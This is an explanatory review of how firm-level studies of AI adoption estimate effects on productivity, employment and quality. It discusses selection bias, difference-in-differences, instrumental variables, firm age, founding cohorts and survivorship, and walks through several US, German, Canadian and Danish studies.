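# Firm Age, Founding Cohort, Self-Selection and Survivorship in Studies of AI Adoption by Firms

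## How firm-level AI studies work and four ways they can mislead

Firm-level studies of AI adoption compare firms that use AI with firms that do not, to estimate how AI affects output per worker, employment, and the quality of what firms sell. Such studies have multiplied since about 2020. *From the firm- to the application-level* (Castellacci, 2026) reviews 44 firm-level studies of AI, 35 on its adoption and the rest on its invention. A difficulty throughout this literature is that firms choose whether to use AI, and those that do differ from the rest in ways that affect the outcomes under study.

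Researchers identify AI adopters, the firms that use AI, through surveys, spending records, job advertisements and staff résumés, or software logs. The wording of a survey question alone can more than double the count. Castellacci cites US survey evidence in which 7% of firms say they use AI to produce goods or services and 17% say they use it in any business function. *A.I. Adoption in America* (2024), an early US benchmark, draws on a survey of more than 850,000 firms and links 447,000 of them to government records of employment and revenue. Just under 6% used at least one AI-related technology in production. This definition counts a firm with one small AI tool the same as a firm that runs its factory on machine vision.

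### What the studies measure

Labor productivity is output per worker. Total factor productivity, or TFP, is output relative to all measured inputs, usually labor, capital and materials. De Loecker and Syverson (2021), in *An Industrial Organization Perspective on Productivity*, write TFP as Ω = Q / F, where Q is a firm's output and F is a function of those inputs. Ω is the part of output that the inputs do not explain.

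Labor productivity and TFP can give different results for the same use of AI. Suppose a firm with 50 workers and $10 million of output buys AI software, and ten workers leave while output stays the same. Labor productivity rises by 25%, from $200,000 to $250,000 per worker. But if the software costs as much as the ten workers did, the firm is using as many resources as before, and its TFP is unchanged. Economists often prefer TFP for this reason, but many studies use labor productivity because TFP needs richer data and stronger assumptions. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (2026) uses a simpler measure still, revenue per employee. Revenue depends on both prices and quantities, so a firm that raises its prices can look more productive without making anything more.

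Headcount is easier to obtain, since tax and census records contain it. Quality is the hardest of the four. Company accounts don't report it, so researchers use proxies such as customer ratings or error rates.

Firms differed widely on these measures long before AI. De Loecker and Syverson report that in a typical, narrowly defined manufacturing industry in the United States or Canada, a producer at the 90th percentile gets about twice as much output from the same inputs as a producer at the 10th. A firm near the top one year will probably be near the top the next. Castellacci describes the estimated effects of AI on productivity as positive on average but limited in size. Because firms already differ so much, even a mild tendency for more productive firms to adopt AI can create a productivity gap between adopters and non-adopters that is larger than the effect of AI.

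### Why evidence about tasks does not settle what happens to firms

The best-controlled evidence on AI and productivity concerns single tasks. Researchers give an AI tool to some workers but not others, then compare the speed and quality of their work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the usual productivity gain at 20–60% in controlled studies and 15–30% in most experiments in real workplaces. These figures can't be read directly as forecasts for whole companies, for several reasons.

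A job consists of many tasks, and the slow ones limit how much AI can raise total output. Suppose a developer spends 30% of the week writing code and AI doubles the speed of that work. This saves 15% of the week, which allows at most about 18% more output, and only if everything else keeps up. Imas points out in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?* that the developer still has to wait for code reviews and attend meetings. For the same reason, *Writing vs shipping code* measures productivity at successive points between writing software and releasing it.

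The gain from automating one step also depends on the steps next to it. In the model of *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), a firm may give AI a step that a person would do better in isolation, because AI already does the steps on either side and the whole chain can then run without a handover. Productivity in the model therefore need not rise smoothly as AI improves. This is one possible explanation for the J-curve, in which measured performance falls after adoption and later rises.

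Employment also depends on what the employer does with the time saved. If customers want more of the product, the firm can sell more and may hire; otherwise, it can make the same amount with fewer people. In the theoretical model in *Organizing Intelligence* (2026), the workforce shrinks even while output rises when output per agent, human or AI, grows faster than sales. A task experiment measures output per agent but not sales.

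Finally, people in experiments often receive training and an instruction to use the tool, while employees at large may receive neither. The ChatGPT data in *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) show that firms with access to the same system use it very unevenly across workers, job titles and industries. Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer (2025), in *Adoption of AI by Firms*, conclude that turning task results into estimates for firms remains difficult. Learning how AI affects firms requires studying firms, which brings back the problem that firms choose whether to adopt it.

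### The selection identity

Every firm has two possible headcounts for next year: one if it uses AI and one if it does not. Researchers only ever see one of the two. For adopters they see the headcount with AI, for other firms the headcount without it. The difference between the two group averages always splits into two parts, by simple arithmetic:

observed gap = average effect on adopters + selection bias

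The average effect on adopters is their headcount with AI minus the headcount they would have had without it. Selection bias is the headcount adopters would have had without AI minus the headcount of the other firms. This part of the gap between adopters and other firms would exist even if AI did nothing.

The textbook chapter *The Experimental Ideal* illustrates the identity with hospitals. In a US health survey for 2005, people who had spent a night in hospital during the past year rated their health at 2.79 on average, on a scale from 1 (excellent) to 5 (poor), while everyone else averaged 2.07. The hospital group reported worse health because sick people go to hospital, so selection bias makes a useful treatment look harmful. In studies of AI, the bias more often runs the other way, because strong firms adopt AI and their existing strength is mistaken for an effect of the technology.

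To illustrate the same identity with invented firms, suppose adopters start with 150 workers on average and have been growing by 6% a year, while other firms start with 100 and have been growing by 2%. AI adds one percentage point to the growth of the firms that use it.

| | Headcount at the start | Earlier growth per year | Growth in the first year of AI | Headcount a year later | Headcount a year later without AI |
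|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adopters | 150 | 6% | 7% | 160.5 | 159 |
| Other firms | 100 | 2% | 2% | 102 | 102 |

After a year the observed gap is 58.5 workers. AI accounts for 1.5 of them. The remaining 57 are selection bias.

### Three designs and what each assumes

A cross-sectional study compares different firms at one point in time. In the example, it finds that adopters are about 57% larger than other firms, but that gap alone doesn't show that AI made them larger. Researchers usually adjust for industry, size and other characteristics first. They then assume that, among firms alike in everything the study measures, adopters would have done as well without AI as the non-adopters did. The estimate still includes the effects of any differences the data leave out, such as the quality of the managers.

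A difference-in-differences study subtracts the change at other firms from the change at adopters over the same period, which removes any fixed difference between the groups. In the example, adopters grew by 7% and other firms by 2%, so the estimate is 5 points. That is much better than 57% but still five times the true effect.

The comparison goes wrong because the design assumes parallel trends. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) defines this as the assumption that, without the treatment, the average outcomes of the two groups would have evolved in parallel. Adopters and other firms in the example were already four points apart. The paper adds a less visible condition, that the treatment has no effect before it begins. A firm that freezes hiring a year before it installs its AI system would violate this condition.

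*A formal approach to variable selection in difference-in-differences* (2026) restates parallel trends in a form that fits the identity. Selection bias, the gap that would exist without treatment, can be any size but must be the same before and after treatment. In the example it was 50 workers at the start and 57 a year later, so a difference-in-differences estimate measured in workers includes the extra seven in the effect of AI.

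No study can check this assumption directly, as *Confounding and Regression Adjustment in Difference-in-Differences* (2019) explains, because nobody observes how adopters would have fared without AI after the date of adoption. Researchers look instead at the years before. If the two groups moved together then, the assumption becomes more believable, though not certain. If they did not, one remedy is to subtract each group's earlier trend. That gives 7 − 6 = 1 point for adopters, 2 − 2 = 0 for other firms, and the correct answer of 1 point. The remedy has a price, since it assumes that the old trends would have continued. Had the adopters been young firms whose growth was about to slow from 6% to 5% anyway, AI would really have added 2 points, and the correction would still have returned 1. (Firms that adopt in different years raise a further complication, for which econometricians have built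 special estimators.)

In a randomized trial, researchers randomly choose which firms get AI, or help in using it. Say a lottery gives AI to half of the fast-growing firms in the example. The winners grow by 7% and the losers by 6%, and the difference of one percentage point is the true effect. The design assumes that, apart from AI, the two groups differ only by chance from the draw until the final measurement. Researchers don't need to adjust for size, age or ambition, because the lottery spreads them evenly, apart from chance differences that matter less as the trial grows.

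Cunningham's *Potential Outcomes and Randomization* shows how selection can distort an estimate, using a simulation of 100,000 patients in which a ventilator lengthens life by 0.59 years on average. When a doctor gives ventilators to exactly those patients who will benefit, a simple comparison of treated and untreated patients gives an estimate of 0.24 years. When a second doctor assigns ventilators without regard to benefit, the same comparison gives 0.56 years.

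A randomized trial measures the effect of whatever was assigned at random, which may not be AI itself. *Mapping AI into Production* reports a trial with 515 high-growth startups. According to Harvard Business School, every firm received credits for AI services, access to leading models and technical training. The treatment group also received case studies of how companies built around AI organize their work, while the control group attended workshops on general entrepreneurship. The trial therefore measures the value of knowing where AI is useful and does not compare firms that have AI with firms that lack it.

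When researchers cannot randomly assign AI to firms, they sometimes use an instrumental variable, which is something that shifts adoption but affects the outcome only through adoption. *The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) studied American manufacturers with an instrument based on whether a shortage of AI expertise kept a plant from adopting. The instrument fails if such a shortage also harms a plant in other ways, and data alone can rarely rule that out. The estimate also describes only the firms whose decision the instrument changes. McElheran and colleagues acknowledge this limit and do not extend their result to digitally advanced businesses that would have adopted AI anyway.

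### Four distortions

Firm age is the number of years since a firm, or its oldest establishment, began operating. Young firms that survive tend to grow fast with or without AI, and they also adopt it more often. Czarnitzki and colleagues find this in German data for 2019–2025 and cite similar results for France, South Korea, the United States and the OECD countries. In the 2025 German data, the link between youth and adoption is stronger for generative AI than for AI in general. Young firms have fewer old systems to replace and fewer settled routines to change. A study that compares young adopters with old non-adopters therefore counts growth due to youth as an effect of AI.

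A founding cohort is the group of firms founded, or first financed, in the same period. Its members share the investment climate, prices and tools of their early years. A company founded in 2023 could organize itself around generative AI from its first day, unlike one founded in 2013. Firms that build AI into their work or product from the start are called AI-native firms. Data from a single year can't separate the effects of age and founding cohort, since every firm founded in 2020 is six years old in 2026. Separating them takes data from several years, which allows, for instance, a comparison of firms that were three years old in 2018 with firms that were three years old in 2025.

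An adoption cohort is the group of firms that first used AI in the same period. A manufacturer founded in 1995 that installed its first AI system in 2021 belongs to the founding cohort of 1995 and the adoption cohort of 2021. *Does the AI Productivity Dividend Diminish?* (2026) follows yearly adoption cohorts of firms that took up advanced AI between 2017 and 2021 and compares them with firms that never did. Its data stop at 2022 to exclude the effects of generative AI. Economists sometimes use the word "vintage" for firm age, founding cohort or adoption cohort, so it is easy to mistake a finding about one for a finding about another.

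Self-selection arises because firms choose whether to adopt AI. In the German data, firms with continuous research and development were about 15 percentage points more likely to adopt AI than firms that neither did research nor introduced anything new, and larger firms were more likely to adopt than smaller ones. Self-selection can also make AI look less effective than it is. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* finds that heavy adopters do not uniformly earn more revenue per employee, and suggests as one explanation that, outside the technology sector, companies with less productive staff may find AI more attractive.

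Self-selection also limits how well a correct estimate applies to other firms. Cunningham gives an example of ten patients, in which a doctor who knows each person's prospects puts five of them on ventilators. Those five gain 4.4 years of life on average, while the other five would have lost an average of 3.2 if ventilated. Managers know less than that doctor, but they too adopt AI where they expect a benefit, so the average effect on adopters may poorly predict the effect on firms that did not adopt.

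Survivorship bias arises when firms that closed or left the data are missing from the comparison. De Loecker and Syverson report that more productive firms are more likely to survive, and call this perhaps the most widely documented of several traits linked to high productivity, including size, profit and fast growth. If the disruption of adopting AI drives some firms out of business, a study of the remaining firms includes only the adopters that survived, which makes AI look better than it was. If AI keeps weak firms alive, they lower the adopters' average and make AI look worse. McElheran and colleagues note that the higher growth they find among early adopters holds for plants and firms that survived.

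### Four readings of the evidence

Researchers who accept all of this still disagree about what the studies show. Some hold that adopters were already larger, faster-growing and more technical than other firms, so most of the observed gap is selection bias. Others think AI raises performance, but only after a costly adjustment period, and that young firms lose less and grow faster than old ones. A third group expects the effect to appear in new firms organized around AI rather than in established companies. The strictest researchers distrust every correction to observational data and would settle the question only with randomized trials.

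## The view that adopters were already different

Researchers who hold this view can still think AI is useful. Their best evidence that adopters were ahead long before they used AI comes from employment records going back four decades, to a time when very few firms could have used these technologies.

### Forty years of employment records

*Advanced Technology Adoption* (Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues, 2023) draws on the 2019 Annual Business Survey, in which US firms reported whether they had used five technologies in 2016–2018: AI, robots, dedicated equipment such as computer-controlled machine tools, specialized software and cloud computing. Only 3.2% of firms used AI and 2% used robots. Larger firms were more likely to use each of the five, even within narrow industries. Among firms in the top 1% of their industry by employment, 5.5% used AI, compared with 3.1% of firms between the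 50th and 75th percentiles.

The technology may have helped these firms grow, or firms that were already large and growing may have been readier to adopt it. To tell the two apart, the team took every establishment (a single site, such as a plant or a shop) that belonged to a surveyed firm in 2018 and traced its employment back as far as 1978. They then estimated this equation:

employment = cohort effect + industry-by-year effect + γ(c) × Adopter + δ(t) × Adopter + error

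Employment is measured on a scale close to a logarithm, so differences can be read roughly as percentages. Adopter equals 1 if the firm that owned the establishment in 2018 used the technology, and 0 otherwise. The cohort effect sets a starting level for each founding cohort, based on when the establishment was founded rather than the firm. The industry-by-year effect accounts for anything that affected a whole industry in a given year, such as a slump in construction. γ(c) measures how much larger adopters' establishments were in each founding cohort, and δ(t) measures how the gap between adopters and others changed over time.

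Adopters' sites were larger from the start. At entry, the sites of firms that would later use robots employed 24.3% more people than other firms' sites in the 1977–1984 cohort, and 14.7% more in the 1999–2005 cohort. The sites of future robot users also grew faster, by 0.8% a year in 1978–1998. Robots spread quickly only from the late 1990s, and AI mostly in 2016–2018. Yet the sites of firms that later used AI were also larger and growing faster decades earlier.

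Adopters' growth advantage fell to 0.4% a year in 1999–2018, once robots had become common. If robots had caused the extra growth, the advantage should have widened. Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that automation technologies had small or negative effects on employment at the firms that used them. This fits what firms reported in the same survey, where 65% of robot users and 30% of software users, weighted by employment, said they used the technology to automate work.

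These figures imply that the employment gap for the oldest robot-using cohort nearly doubled between entry and 2018. An economist with only 2018 data could easily attribute the whole gap to robots.

The study has no data on when each firm adopted, a serious limitation acknowledged in the paper. It could only compare decades when a technology was rare across the country with decades when it was common. The record covers about twenty years of wide use for robots but only about three for AI, at the very end. If AI had added two percentage points to adopters' growth in both 2017 and 2018, the yearly average for 1999–2018 would have risen by only 0.2 points. The study is therefore strong evidence that AI adopters were different beforehand, but weak evidence about what AI did to them.

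### Who adopts now

The same kind of firm leads in adopting generative AI. In *How Organizations Use AI*, economists at OpenAI, Columbia and Wharton matched buyers of ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's workplace product, to the financial accounts of US public companies. In 2024 the median buyer had 2,934 workers and about $2.3 billion in revenue, compared with 424 workers and $210 million at the median among other public firms. Within the same industry and year, the top 5% of firms by revenue were 11.3 percentage points more likely to adopt than the rest.

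Some of those buyers already had the product in 2024, so the medians alone can't rule out an effect of AI. The study therefore also looks at spending from before ChatGPT's launch in 2022, which ChatGPT can't have caused. Firms that had built up more research spending per employee by 2021 were more likely to buy ChatGPT Enterprise in 2024–2025. The same held for accumulated spending on sales and administration, although that link was no longer statistically significant when the economists left out technology and research-heavy sectors.

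Surveys show a similar pattern among other firms. Bonney, Breaux and colleagues (2026), in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, found that US firms with stronger commercial performance also use AI more broadly, though a correlation at one point in time does not establish the direction of cause. They also report that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026, but that the share was 32% when weighted by employment, because adopters are larger. By October 2026 the share had reached 40.7% among firms with 250 or more employees and 23.8% among those with 20 to 49, according to Census figures that Willison (2026) charted in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*.

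For *Firm Data on AI* (2026), Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues surveyed senior executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, the United Kingdom, Germany and Australia. Larger, more productive and better-paying firms were more likely to use AI, and older firms were less likely.

The traits that set adopters apart depend on the kind of AI. *Who Adopts AI?* (Pulito, Pytlikova and colleagues, 2026) linked two Danish surveys to official registers and measured each firm's workforce in 2022, before the adoption it observed in 2023 and 2024. Large firms with good digital infrastructure led adoption of every type of AI. But firms with many science and engineering graduates tended to adopt machine learning and similar tools, while firms with many graduates in other subjects tended to adopt generative AI. A study that controls only for technical staff would therefore miss part of how generative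 AI users differ from other firms.

### Why counts of adopters differ so much

Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates of AI adoption differ by more than a factor of ten. The most frequent US count is the Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey, which runs every two weeks. Tabarrok's *AI and Employment* (2026) traces how the survey's results changed with its wording. For *Artificial Intelligence, Productivity, and the Workforce* (2026), Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues asked nearly 750 executives, mostly chief financial officers, whether their companies had invested in AI. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026) uses payments to AI vendors by customers of Ramp, a corporate card company. The newest Census rate in the table comes from Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*.

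| Source | What counts as adoption | Period | Share of firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Census, in Tabarrok | Use in producing goods or services | Late 2025 | About 10% |
| Census, in *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* | Use in any business function | November 2025 – January 2026 | 18% |
| Census, in Kent Applied | Use in any business function | September – October 2026 | 24.6% |
| Baslandze and colleagues | Investment in AI | 2025 | 58.5% |
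| Yotzov and colleagues | Use of AI, as reported by executives | November 2025 – January 2026 | 69% |
| FRED Blog | A payment for an AI product | September 2026 | More than half |

Differences in survey wording explain part of the spread in measured adoption rates. When the Census Bureau broadened its question in November 2025, its adoption rate rose from about 10% to about 18%, though firms could have changed little in those few weeks.

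The mix of firms also matters. The Census Bureau counts every firm equally, whatever its size, and small firms far outnumber large ones, while the median company in the survey by Baslandze and colleagues had 118 employees. Large firms are also more willing to answer surveys. In the Danish data of Pulito and colleagues, responding firms averaged 90 employees, compared with 36 in the whole population, so the researchers had to weight the answers to correct for this.

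Finally, employees may use AI without the firm counting as an adopter. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compares the 18% of US firms that counted as adopters in late 2025 with the roughly 41% of individuals who reported using generative AI for work.

These choices affect estimates of what AI does because they determine which firms count as adopters. A strict definition leaves a small, unusual set of adopters and counts many light users as non-adopters. Under a loose definition, most firms are adopters and the few that remain are the unusual ones. *How Organizations Use AI* counts public firms without a ChatGPT Enterprise account as non-adopters, even though some may use a rival's system, and warns that this could make the gap between the groups look smaller than it is.

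### What cross-sectional studies found

Early studies mostly compared different firms in the same year. *Artificial intelligence and firm-level productivity* (Czarnitzki, Fernández and Rammer, 2023) used a German survey of 5,851 firms for 2018, of which 409 used AI. The AI users had an average of 245 employees, compared with 84 for the others. Half of the AI users did research continuously, compared with 19% of the others.

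With the same labor, capital and materials, AI users sold 13.9% more than non-users. The gap fell to 5.5–5.7% when the researchers also adjusted for industry, firm age, research, new technology and software spending. Differences in these factors thus accounted for more than half of the original gap.

Czarnitzki and colleagues then tried instrumental variables: how many firms in the industry used AI, how much the firm had spent on innovation in the past, and whether staff had resisted innovation. If strong firms choose AI, a valid instrument should normally lower the estimate, but the estimate rose about twentyfold, which would mean AI more than triples sales. They call the coefficients somewhat high. Past innovation spending is a doubtful instrument, since firms that spend heavily on innovation may be more productive for reasons unrelated to AI. When the researchers reweighted the other firms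 to resemble the AI users, the estimate fell to roughly 30%.

Their last approach looked at growth between 2017 and 2018. AI users' sales grew 1.2 percentage points faster than those of other firms with similar changes in inputs, or 4.4 to 6.2 points faster in instrumental-variable estimates. The 1.2 points can't be compared directly with the 13.9%, because the first is a difference in one year's growth and the second is a difference in levels that may have built up over many years. But the growth estimate is a better guide to what recent AI investment might have done.

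Another influential study, by Babina, Fedyk, He and Hodson (2024), measured AI investment through workers' résumés and job advertisements that mention AI skills. According to Czarnitzki and colleagues, who describe a 2022 draft, firms that invested in AI grew faster in sales, employment and market value, mainly because they brought out more new products. On the selection view, the plans for new products may have come before the AI investment, since a company that expects to launch products has good reason to hire AI specialists.

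Vu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Waiting for Takeoff*, linked a Statistics Canada survey to tax records to compare firms before and after they first used AI in 2020 or 2021. These firms were 10–35% more productive than non-adopters in the years studied, both before and after adoption. Their productivity did not consistently grow faster afterwards, and in one model it grew more slowly in 2022. The significance tests are not very reliable, because the researchers grouped firms into only three size classes when they calculated the margins of error, but the productivity gap before adoption doesn't depend on those tests.

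### Comparing a firm with its own past

*AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* covers 510 companies over 2016–2025. A language model, GPT-5-mini, scored each company's use of AI in each year from 1 (no current use) to 5 (deep integration across the business), based on passages about AI in the annual reports that large US companies must file with the regulator. In 2025, 11% of companies scored 5 and another 10% scored 4.

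The study first compares headcount across companies, then adds firm effects to compare each company with its own average over the period. A third version also limits the comparison to companies in the same sector and year. The study reports differences in logarithms, which the table converts into percentages relative to companies with a score of 1.

| Use of AI | Across companies | Against the company's own past | Also within the same sector and year |
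|---|---|---|---|
| Exploration (2) | +17% | −4% | −4% |
| Pilot (3) | +27% | 0% | −1% |
| Used in production (4) | +52% | +2% | 0% |
| Deep integration (5) | +102% | +29% | +19% |

Deep adopters are about twice as large as companies without AI. But a company that moves to deep integration is only 19–29% larger than its own record would suggest, and at lower levels of integration the difference almost disappears. The authors lean towards reverse causality, in which large companies adopt earlier because they have more data, more money for experiments, and more revenue over which to spread the fixed cost.

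Market value follows the same pattern. Deep adopters were worth about 2.7 times as much as companies without AI, relative to the book value of their assets. The difference is no longer distinguishable from zero once the study adds firm effects. Investors seem to have valued these companies highly before they adopted.

Some gaps, however, grew when the study added firm effects. Deep adopters' profit margins were 3.8 percentage points higher in the comparison across companies and 5.7 points higher with firm effects. Outside the technology sector, their headcount gap rose from 11% to 22%, though few companies there were deep adopters. The sharp drop in the headcount figures therefore comes largely from technology companies.

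### What executives report

In executive surveys, researchers ask managers how much AI changed their own company, so managers have to imagine the company without AI. Because this method doesn't compare firms with each other, prior differences in size or growth don't distort the answer. However, the answer's accuracy depends on the manager's judgment.

In the survey by Yotzov and colleagues, more than 90% of managers reported no effect from AI on employment over the past three years, and 89% reported no effect on sales per employee. But on average, they expect AI to raise productivity by 1.4% and reduce employment by 0.7% over the next three years.

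Baslandze and colleagues estimated the 2025 gain in output per worker from AI in two ways. Executives' direct estimates averaged 1.8%, but subtracting the reported effect on headcount from the reported effect on revenue implied a gain of 0.6%. The researchers suspect that revenue lags behind improvements in quality and workflow, and point out that the implied gain for 2026 is 1.8%, the same as the gain executives reported for 2025. Executives may also overrate a tool they chose to buy.

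Both figures are small compared with the 13.9% gap in the German data and the 10–35% gap in Canada. The comparison is rough because the countries, years and measures differ, but it suggests that AI can account for only a small part of gaps that large.

### Objections to the selection view

A large selection bias does not imply a small effect. In the previous section's invented example, selection bias made up nearly the whole gap, yet AI still sped up growth. In the employment records, robot users' growth advantage fell from 0.8% a year to 0.4% after the late 1990s, but it might have shrunk anyway as their sites matured. If it would have fallen to 0.1% without robots, then robots added 0.3 points. If it would have stayed at 0.8%, robots reduced it by 0.4 points. Acemoglu and colleagues can't tell which of these happened, because they have no record of the same firms without robots.

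The corrections can also remove too much. Czarnitzki and colleagues concede that spending on software may include spending on AI, so adjusting for it may remove part of the effect they want to measure. Comparing a company with its own past relies on dating adoption correctly. In the S&P 500 data, Chipotle's score falls from 4 in 2018 to 1 in 2020, and Apple scores 1 in every year even though it presented AI features at its developer conference in 2025. Such scores may reflect what a company chose to write in its annual report more than what it did. Random errors in adoption scores usually pull estimates towards zero, and the pull is stronger when a study uses only changes over time.

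The other problem is that much of this evidence is old. The employment records and the German survey stop in 2018, and the Canadian firms adopted AI before ChatGPT existed. A firm that trained its own machine-learning model in 2018 had to hire specialists and prepare its data, whereas a firm in 2026 can buy a subscription. Different firms are therefore likely to adopt AI now, and their gains are likely to differ too. The S&P 500 study and the executive surveys cover generative AI and find few productivity gains so far, but most of their adopters have used it only for a short time. If McElheran and colleagues are right that gains arrive years after adoption, data this early would show little gain even at firms where AI eventually raises productivity.

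## The view that gains come late and depend on firm age

On this view, the effects in early data are small because firms are still at the bottom of the J-curve, the temporary fall in performance after adoption. The fall is deeper for firms that have to change more, and older firms usually have more to change.

### Why performance might fall first

The idea began as a point about accounting. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, argued that a firm adopting a major new technology also has to train people, redesign its processes and write software. Suppose a firm takes 10 of its 100 workers off their usual jobs for a year to do this. Output and measured productivity both fall by about 10%, because the firm's accounts count the ten salaries as a cost but not the new processes as an asset. Later the new processes raise output, and productivity looks better than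 it really is because the accounts left out the earlier investment. The 2021 journal version corrected US figures for such hidden investment in computer hardware and software. By the end of 2017, corrected TFP was 15.9% above the official level.

In this version the firm is not really doing worse, but McElheran and colleagues argue that factories also suffer real losses. A learning algorithm that adjusts the settings of a production line has to try new settings, and some will be worse than the old ones. Managers who don't yet trust the system may keep the old line running as a backup, and half-finished goods may pile up between a faster step and a slower one.

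Older factories should lose more because they depend more on accumulated know-how, while a new firm has little of it to lose. McElheran and colleagues cite research on an American car plant where workers wrote problems on whiteboards and managers turned the notes into fixes for the whole plant. If software takes over the monitoring, workers may stop writing the notes, and the plant would then lose a source of knowledge before the software can replace it.

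### Three estimates of the early loss

McElheran and colleagues used two sets of US Census data on manufacturing. The first covers about 28,500 plants in 2021, with detailed answers on AI, management and equipment. On average, these plants were 29 years old and had about 170 workers. The second follows about 55,000 firms from 2012 to 2017 and then tracks their growth to 2021.

The researchers combined each plant's answers into an index of AI use. They report effects for a difference of one standard deviation, a measure of how widely plants differ. Since 77% of plants used no AI in 2021, a plant one standard deviation above the average used it much more than most.

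| Comparison | Data | Performance with one standard deviation more AI use |
|---|---|---|
| Different plants, adjusted for many traits | Plants, 2021 | TFP 1.33% lower |
| Each firm with its own past | Firms, 2012 and 2017 | Value added 1.9% lower for the same inputs |
| Instrumental variable | Plants, 2021 | TFP 44% lower |

The first estimate went from positive to negative as the researchers added controls. When they adjusted only for other data tools, plants with more AI had about 10% higher value added (sales minus the cost of materials and other purchases). After they also adjusted for computer equipment, industry and size, the gap was close to zero. It became clearly negative only when they added the value of each plant's machinery and buildings. Plants with more equipment use more AI, so researchers without data on equipment would attribute to AI output that the machines produced.

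The remaining gap of 1.33% is about two standard errors from zero and may predate AI. Plants with low labor productivity in 2019 tended to use more AI in 2021, although that link is weak. McElheran, Yang and colleagues (2026) report in a companion paper, *The Adoption of Industrial AI in America*, that earlier productivity does not predict AI use. Either way, these adopters, unlike those in the previous section, were not ahead before they adopted AI, so selection could even make AI look worse than it is.

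Comparing a firm with its own past removes the effect of any weakness that stays constant. McElheran and colleagues made this comparison by assuming that no firm used AI in 2012 and measuring the change up to 2017. Sales fell by 2.6% for each standard deviation of AI use, and profits fell too, though that estimate is less precise. The method cannot remove the effect of a weakness that developed between those years, so a firm that ran into trouble in 2014 and bought an AI system in 2016 would still appear as a case of AI reducing sales.

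The evidence for the rising part of the curve is growth after 2017. Among firms still operating in 2021, one standard deviation more AI use in 2017 went with 0.8% more employment growth, 0.5% more sales growth and 0.3% more growth in sales per worker over four years. These figures don't add up because they adjust for different starting levels. The extra sales growth makes up less than a fifth of the earlier 2.6% loss, so firms had started to recover but were not yet ahead. McElheran and colleagues don't know the year in which each firm adopted AI, so they can't say when the gains overtake the losses. They also expect some remaining selection bias to make the growth estimates too high.

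### How the instrument works

The 44% estimate needs more explanation because it is more than thirty times as large as the first. In the 2021 survey, plant managers reported what had prevented or delayed their use of AI. About 43% named cost, 28% saw no use for AI, and 12% named a lack of AI expertise. The instrument, which the researchers call "no lack of AI expertise", is whether a manager did not name that last obstacle.

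They argue that this answer affects AI use without otherwise affecting productivity. Most plant managers had held their jobs for more than five years, so their employers probably didn't hire them for AI skills. A factory can also be well run without any AI expertise. The researchers adjust for workers' education and for management practices, in case AI expertise goes along with general competence.

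The estimate is the ratio of two differences. Plants with no reported shortage of expertise scored 0.083 standard deviations higher on the AI index, and their labor productivity was about 6% lower. If AI explains the whole 6%, then the effect of one full standard deviation is about twelve times as large, since 1 / 0.083 ≈ 12. On the study's logarithmic scale, this gives −0.064 / 0.083 ≈ −0.77, or a 54% loss of labor productivity. The same method gives the 44% loss of TFP, with a conventional 95% confidence interval from roughly 13% to 65%.

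The division also multiplies any error by twelve. If plants without a reported shortage were 2% less productive for some reason unrelated to AI, the estimated TFP loss would shrink from 44% to about 29%.

The estimate applies only to plants whose AI use depends on expertise. McElheran and colleagues put these at about 3% of the sample, or some 850 plants. These plants belonged to firms with several plants more often than the average plant did, and they spent more on cloud computing. But they had digitized less of their information, so their AI systems probably had less data to learn from.

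### Is the instrument credible?

McElheran and colleagues checked whether plants without AI expertise were simply badly run. If they were, plants without a shortage should be more productive, but they are less productive. The researchers also used a different survey answer as the instrument, that AI was already in wide use at the plant. This gave an effect of about +7%, statistically indistinguishable from zero, so the large loss does not come from the survey question itself.

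The most demanding check uses plants where expertise should make no difference to AI use. Job shops, which make small custom batches, rarely have enough repeated data to train an AI system, and firms with a single plant are often too small to justify one. The instrument did not predict AI use in either group, so if it affects productivity only through AI, it should not predict productivity there either. The estimated differences in productivity were small, at about −2% for job shops and −1% for single-plant firms, but the data are consistent with anything from −8% to +4% for job shops and from −6% to +5% for single-plant firms. The 6% gap in the full sample falls inside the first range and at the edge of the second, so the check can't rule out that the instrument affects productivity directly.

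Another explanation fits the same data. The shares of managers naming each obstacle add up to almost exactly 100%, which suggests that each manager gave one main answer. If so, managers who named expertise as the obstacle may already have found a use for AI and the money to pay for it, and their plants could be more ambitious and productive than plants whose managers saw no use for AI. The 6% gap would then reflect the strength of the plants that named expertise rather than harm from AI. Managers who answered that AI was already in wide use would also count as having no shortage, so their AI use would determine the instrument, when the instrument should determine AI use.

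The instrument's statistical strength is a smaller problem. Economists judge it by the F statistic, which is higher when the instrument shifts adoption more reliably. McElheran and colleagues do not report one, but their estimates imply a value of about 23, above the traditional threshold of 10. Lee, McCrary and colleagues (2020), in *Valid t-ratio Inference for IV*, showed that the usual test of significance is fully reliable only when F is above 104.7. If the F threshold is kept at 10, they require an estimate to be 3.43 standard errors from zero, and the TFP estimate is only about 2.6 from zero. They also recommend an older test that works for weak instruments. With a single instrument, it checks whether the outcome differs between plants with and without the reported shortage. For labor productivity the difference is 3.6 standard errors from zero, so chance is an unlikely explanation,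 but it remains uncertain whether AI caused the difference.

Another reason for doubt is that the manufacturing study's instrumental-variable estimate for TFP is about 44 times as large as the estimate from a simple comparison. In *How Much Should We Trust Instrumental Variable Estimates in Political Science?*, Lal, Lockhart and colleagues (2023) recalculated 70 instrumental-variable analyses from 67 published articles. The instrument gave a larger effect than the simple comparison in 97% of them, and an effect at least five times as large in 34%. In studies without a randomized instrument, the gap was wider when the instrument was weaker. This pattern almost disappeared where researchers had randomized the instrument. Lal and colleagues conclude that many of the non-randomized instruments probably affect the outcome directly.

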